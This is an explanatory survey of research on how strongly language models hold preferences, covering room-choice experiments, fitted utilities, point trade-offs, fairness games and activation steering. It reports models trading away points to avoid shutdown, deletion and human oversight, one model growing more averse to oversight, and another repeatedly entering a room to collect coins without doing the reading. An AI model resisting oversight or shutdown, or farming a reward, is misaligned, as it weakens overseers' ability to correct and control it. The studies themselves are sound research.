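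Many of these researchers are interested in whether models have welfare. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, assume that satisfying an agent's preferences usually makes it better off, but they do not try to show that models can be well or badly off. The strength of a model's preferences is a separate question from whether it feels anything.

### Four rooms of letters

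Tagliabue and Dung first asked three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, what they would like to talk about. They worded the question in three ways and asked each version 100 times. They then built a virtual hallway with four rooms, each containing 20 letters addressed to the model. One room had letters on the topics that this model had named most often. The other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks such as making lists, and criticism of the model. After a tour in which it saw the beginning of every letter, the model could enter a room, read and answer a letter, return to the hallway or wait. The researchers moved the contents between rooms from session to session so that a habit of entering a particular room would not be mistaken for an interest in its letters.

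The experiment had 90 sessions in all. Each model first had ten sessions of free exploration. In the next ten, the model was given 200 coins, and entering a room began to cost coins once it had read four letters. The room with its favourite topics cost 20 coins, the rooms with coding and repetitive tasks cost 10 each, and the room with criticism cost 2. In the last ten sessions, entering a room earned coins instead, with 2 for the favourite topics and 20 for criticism. The table gives the average share of letters that each model read in its favourite-topics room. Reading at random would give 25 per cent.

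| Model | Free exploration | Entry costs | Entry rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42 per cent | 36 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 per cent | 28 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26 per cent | 27 per cent | 19 per cent |

Opus 4's behaviour agreed with what it said it liked. It began with its favourite topics in nine of the ten free sessions and kept returning to them. When entry cost coins, its demand for those topics fell as a share of the letters it read but rose in number, from 4.6 to 6 per session, because it read more letters altogether. When criticism paid ten times as much, Opus 4 still read slightly more letters on its favourite topics than critical ones (3.6 against 3.3).

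Sonnet 4 had the clearest favourite when it was free to explore. It started with its favourite topics every time and read almost ten letters on them, compared with about two critical ones. But costs nearly removed the difference, and with rewards it read 4.6 critical letters and only 2.5 on its favourite topics. Sonnet 4's preference was therefore stronger than Opus 4's when measured by free exploration, but weaker when measured by resistance to price.

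Claude 3.7 Sonnet readily named favourite topics but showed almost no preference for them in free exploration. When offered rewards, it read more than twice as many critical letters as letters on its favourite topics. It also repeatedly entered and left the critics' room without reading anything, collecting an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. At 20 coins per entry, that takes more than 50 entries, but it read fewer than six letters there. Counting only visits could therefore make it seem strongly drawn to criticism.

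These figures are shares of letters, not of time. Opus 4 spent much of its time waiting in rooms or the hallway and writing about what it had read, so a measure based on minutes might have put reflection first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always stopped exploring after five or six minutes and waited, writing that it had answered every letter. This was probably a mistake caused by the design, because the model kept only its last 100 actions and lost track of how many letters there were. If so, its long wait reflected the false belief that it had finished, not a wish to rest.

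The price test was also weak, because the coins had no other use and the models had no reason to save them. In the eight cost sessions with a recorded balance, Opus 4 finished with at least 128 of its 200 coins, so it never had to give up one room to afford another. A single payment also let a model read as many letters in a room as it liked, which Sonnet 4 did not seem to understand. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they never explained what the coins were for. They found notable agreement between their measures but remain uncertain whether they measured welfare.

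### Strength as a fitted utility

Most researchers use a simpler test, in which a model chooses between two options over and over. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to compare 500 possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They take the strength of a preference to be a difference in utility, which they estimate from how often each option wins. Their formula resembles the logistic one for choice frequencies, but lets each option have its own amount of noise:

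*P* = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Here *μ* is an option's average utility, *σ*² is the variance of that utility from one occasion to the next, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the agent chooses the option with the higher average 84 per cent of the time. If each variance is 2, this falls to 69 per cent.

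Larger models' choices fitted such utilities better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three options formed a cycle, where the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. These models also gave the answer with the highest fitted utility on more than 60 per cent of open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire.

Mazeika and colleagues used the utilities to calculate exchange rates, and found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They assumed that the utility of saving *N* lives is *a* × ln *N* + *b*, with separate constants for each country. If two countries have the same *a* but their values of *b* differ by 0.5, the exchange rate is *e* to the power 0.5 / *a*, which is about 1.6 to 1 when *a* is 1, but about 12 to 1 when *a* is 0.2. A model can therefore have a very lopsided exchange rate partly because its utilities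 depend only weakly on the number of lives saved.

The order of a model's preferences may be easier to establish than the distances between them. A small test had GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 choose among twelve tasks, and measured the strength of a preference by the task's rating relative to doing nothing. Both models rated the same tasks above doing nothing and the same tasks below it, whether they answered freely or in a fixed format. But the sizes of the ratings sometimes differed substantially between models and formats. The rating of a sequence of two tasks tended to rise with the sum of their separate ratings, though the relationship was not exact. Haiku, for example, preferred many single tasks to doing nothing, but preferred doing nothing to sequences of those tasks.

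Neither model had to carry out the tasks it chose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start on whatever they picked. Given a choice between a task and a version twice as long, the models chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. The tasks compared had the same length of output, so a general wish to write less would not explain the difference. The difference was larger in more capable models.

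They also gave the models free time to write about anything, and 84 per cent of the 400 essays were contemplative. They then wrote questions that called for such essays and mixed them with questions people had asked online. Nearly every model preferred the contemplative questions to all the other kinds. This is similar to Premack's finding that what a rat does most when free predicts what will work as a reward, except that here free behaviour predicts a choice.

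Wang and colleagues measure the strength of a model's preferences by how far, on average, its fitted win rates are from 50 per cent. They had to separate this from a bias towards the first or second option. In six of the 20 models, the bias was so large that one position would win at least 76 per cent of the time between two equally attractive questions. They argue that having to do the chosen task gives a model a reason to choose truthfully. But this is true only if the model cares which task it has to do, which is what the experiment is meant to find out.

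Anthropic runs similar tests on its own models and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Its 2025 card for Claude 4 found that Opus 4's strongest preference was to avoid harmful tasks. The model had weaker preferences for free choice over set tasks and for easy tasks over hard ones. Anthropic also reported task preferences in its 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards cover only five features of tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency.

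*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) extends this kind of test to what a model would rather be, by comparing every pair from a list of attributes and reporting how often each attribute wins. An attribute's win rate depends on what else is on the list. Adding ten unpopular attributes would raise the win rates of all the others, even if the model stayed the same.

### What a model will give up

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) take a model's preference to be strong if the model will give up points for it. They told eight models to maximise their score in a game where choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In five scenarios, choosing 3 would also have a bad consequence for the model: less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth, choosing 2 would earn the model free time. They varied the intensity of the consequence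 from 0 to 10, and each model chose 50 times at each level. They measured the strength of an aversion by the level at which the model chose 3 only half the time, so a lower level means a stronger aversion. For the risk of deletion, Claude Opus 4.1 reached this point at 0.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 4.5, where the chance of deletion was nearly even.

Intensity had a statistically reliable effect on choice in 23 of the 48 combinations of eight models and six scenarios. Only five combinations met Mikaelson and colleagues' standard for a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed no trade-off. The standard is strict because it requires choices to change steadily in one direction. Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking the 3 points to never taking them as restrictions on its capabilities became more severe, but this counted as a weak trade-off because the change was irregular. A model that takes the 3 points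 at every level of intensity may simply be following the instruction to maximise its score.

A model might avoid deletion only because a deleted model cannot score in later rounds. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that it was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed its choices. GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, though it should have become less averse if it cared only about future points. GPT-5's aversion to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically reliable, which they count as partial support for the explanation. But the estimated effect had only shrunk from 0.20 to 0.16, and there were a fifth as many trials at each level, so the smaller sample may explain why the effect was no longer reliable.

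In a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, measure how much money a model would give up to avoid an unequal outcome. The model offers another player a share *p* of a sum of money, and keeps everything if the other player refuses. When *p* is at most a half, they suppose that the value of the offer to the model is

(1 − *p*) − *α* × (1 − 2*p*)

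The first part is what the model keeps, and *α* is the strength of its aversion to keeping more than the other player. Offering nothing is worth 1 − *α* and offering half is worth 0.5, so an even split is better whenever *α* is above 0.5. Estimates for people are typically below that. For eight of the nine models with estimates, *α* was between about 1.5 and 3.7. (Gemma 3 always offered nothing, so Cook and colleagues could not estimate it.)

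Small changes in wording changed these offers a lot. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1 per cent when it was advising the player, but offered about 44 per cent when it was the player. When Cook and colleagues described the same choice as a currency trader offering a discount to an institutional buyer, models tended to move towards offering nothing. The most profitable choice is the same in both stories, but the motives involved may differ. Many people would split a windfall with a stranger but not give a bank a discount, and we would not infer that their sense of fairness had weakened. The difference between advising and playing is harder to explain this way, because the stranger stands to gain the same amount in both cases.

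### Choosing and working

If a model strongly prefers an outcome, we might expect it to work harder to bring that outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted utilities to each model's choices among outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and the utilities predicted 94 per cent of its other choices. They then had the models write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese, telling each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The model ranked some of these outcomes highly and others low.

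Judges who did not know which outcome each piece of work was for favoured the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were told how important it was to perform well, they produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time, so they could have done better work. Their work did get worse when success would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work that had no sponsor. Training to avoid helping with harm could explain this result even if the models do not rank outcomes.

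So the same model can have a clear preference when strength is measured by what it chooses, and no detectable preference when strength is measured by how well it works. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they had no more reason to believe in the outcomes when they were only choosing between them. The fitted utilities may therefore predict little about what a model will do outside such choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap. Models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in standard tests of social preferences than in strategic games.

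By contrast, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted at a task that would lead to a donation depended on who would receive it. This is consistent with Zhou and Ackerman, since a model may write each page equally well for any cause but stop sooner for one it likes less.

### Prompts, training and imitation

These tests may measure the wording of a question at least as much as the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results change with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, and are not evidence of a stable utility function. Tagliabue and Dung found that self-reports can be just as unstable. They gave models a 42-item questionnaire on well-being, with scores from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged about 178, but 204 when it had to put its answers in a code block. The answers were not random, since they were consistent with one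 another under each format, but the format seemed to move the model from one coherent set of answers to another.

Training is another problem for self-reports. Tagliabue and Dung found that most of the commercial models they tried for this questionnaire refused to answer as much as 80 to 100 per cent of the time, and they attribute this to developers training models not to describe themselves as having feelings. A model trained to deny or to claim preferences will do so whether or not it has them. Choices have a similar weakness, since a model that avoids harmful tasks may only be complying with its training.

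A motive that comes from training can still be strong. Experimenters also train rats to press levers, and how a rat acquired its motive does not show how much it will now do to act on it. Wang and colleagues also argue that training does not obviously explain an aversion to tedious work, since companies want models that will do it. They could not test whether training explains the aversion, because they had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training.

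The imitation objection is that a model only writes what some character would say. When Cook and colleagues asked models to answer as one of 60 invented people, the choice of person explained about 65 per cent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6 per cent in the other models'. So most of the models did not take on a new sense of fairness with each character. More extreme characters have a larger effect. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found that when a model played an evil character, its preferences among tasks tended slightly towards the opposite of its usual ones. A preference is one agent's ranking of options, so pooling the two characters' choices and calling the result inconsistent would be a mistake.

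### Agreement between independent measures

Tagliabue and Dung answer the sceptic that any single measure is easy to dismiss, but if several independent ones agree across many conditions, they are probably measuring the same thing. However, a model's reports and choices may not be independent. A model that has learned to write like an assistant that loves philosophy will report loving philosophy and also enter the room with the philosophical letters. The agreement would then show that the character is consistent. This matters a great deal for whether the model feels anything, but less for motivational strength, because a model that reliably acts like a lover of philosophy is disposed to choose philosophy, whatever explains the disposition.

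Evidence from inside a model depends less on what the model says. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) combines a model's stated beliefs with its choices to separate mistaken beliefs from unwanted preferences, but states that its methods describe only observable behaviour. In both models they studied, Gilg and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that predicted how much the model favoured each of thousands of tasks. While one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, was reading two tasks, they strengthened the pattern for one task and weakened it for the other. The model picked a given task about 1 per cent of the time with the strongest change in one direction, and about 99 per cent of the time with the strongest change in the other. A random change of the same size had no effect.

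This is the kind of test we need if strength is a causal power, as Mele holds. The same pattern also controlled choices when the model played other characters. When it played an evil character, the pattern became stronger for harmful tasks than for harmless ones, so it seems to track what the current character favours and not just what the tasks are about.

Gilg and colleagues' main tests measured which task the model chose, not how well it did the task. A further experiment could test whether strengthening the pattern for a cause that a sponsor has promised to fund makes the model write a better grant proposal. If it did, the pattern would affect both the model's choices and its effort. If only its choices changed, this would support Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion that a model can choose an outcome without working harder for it.
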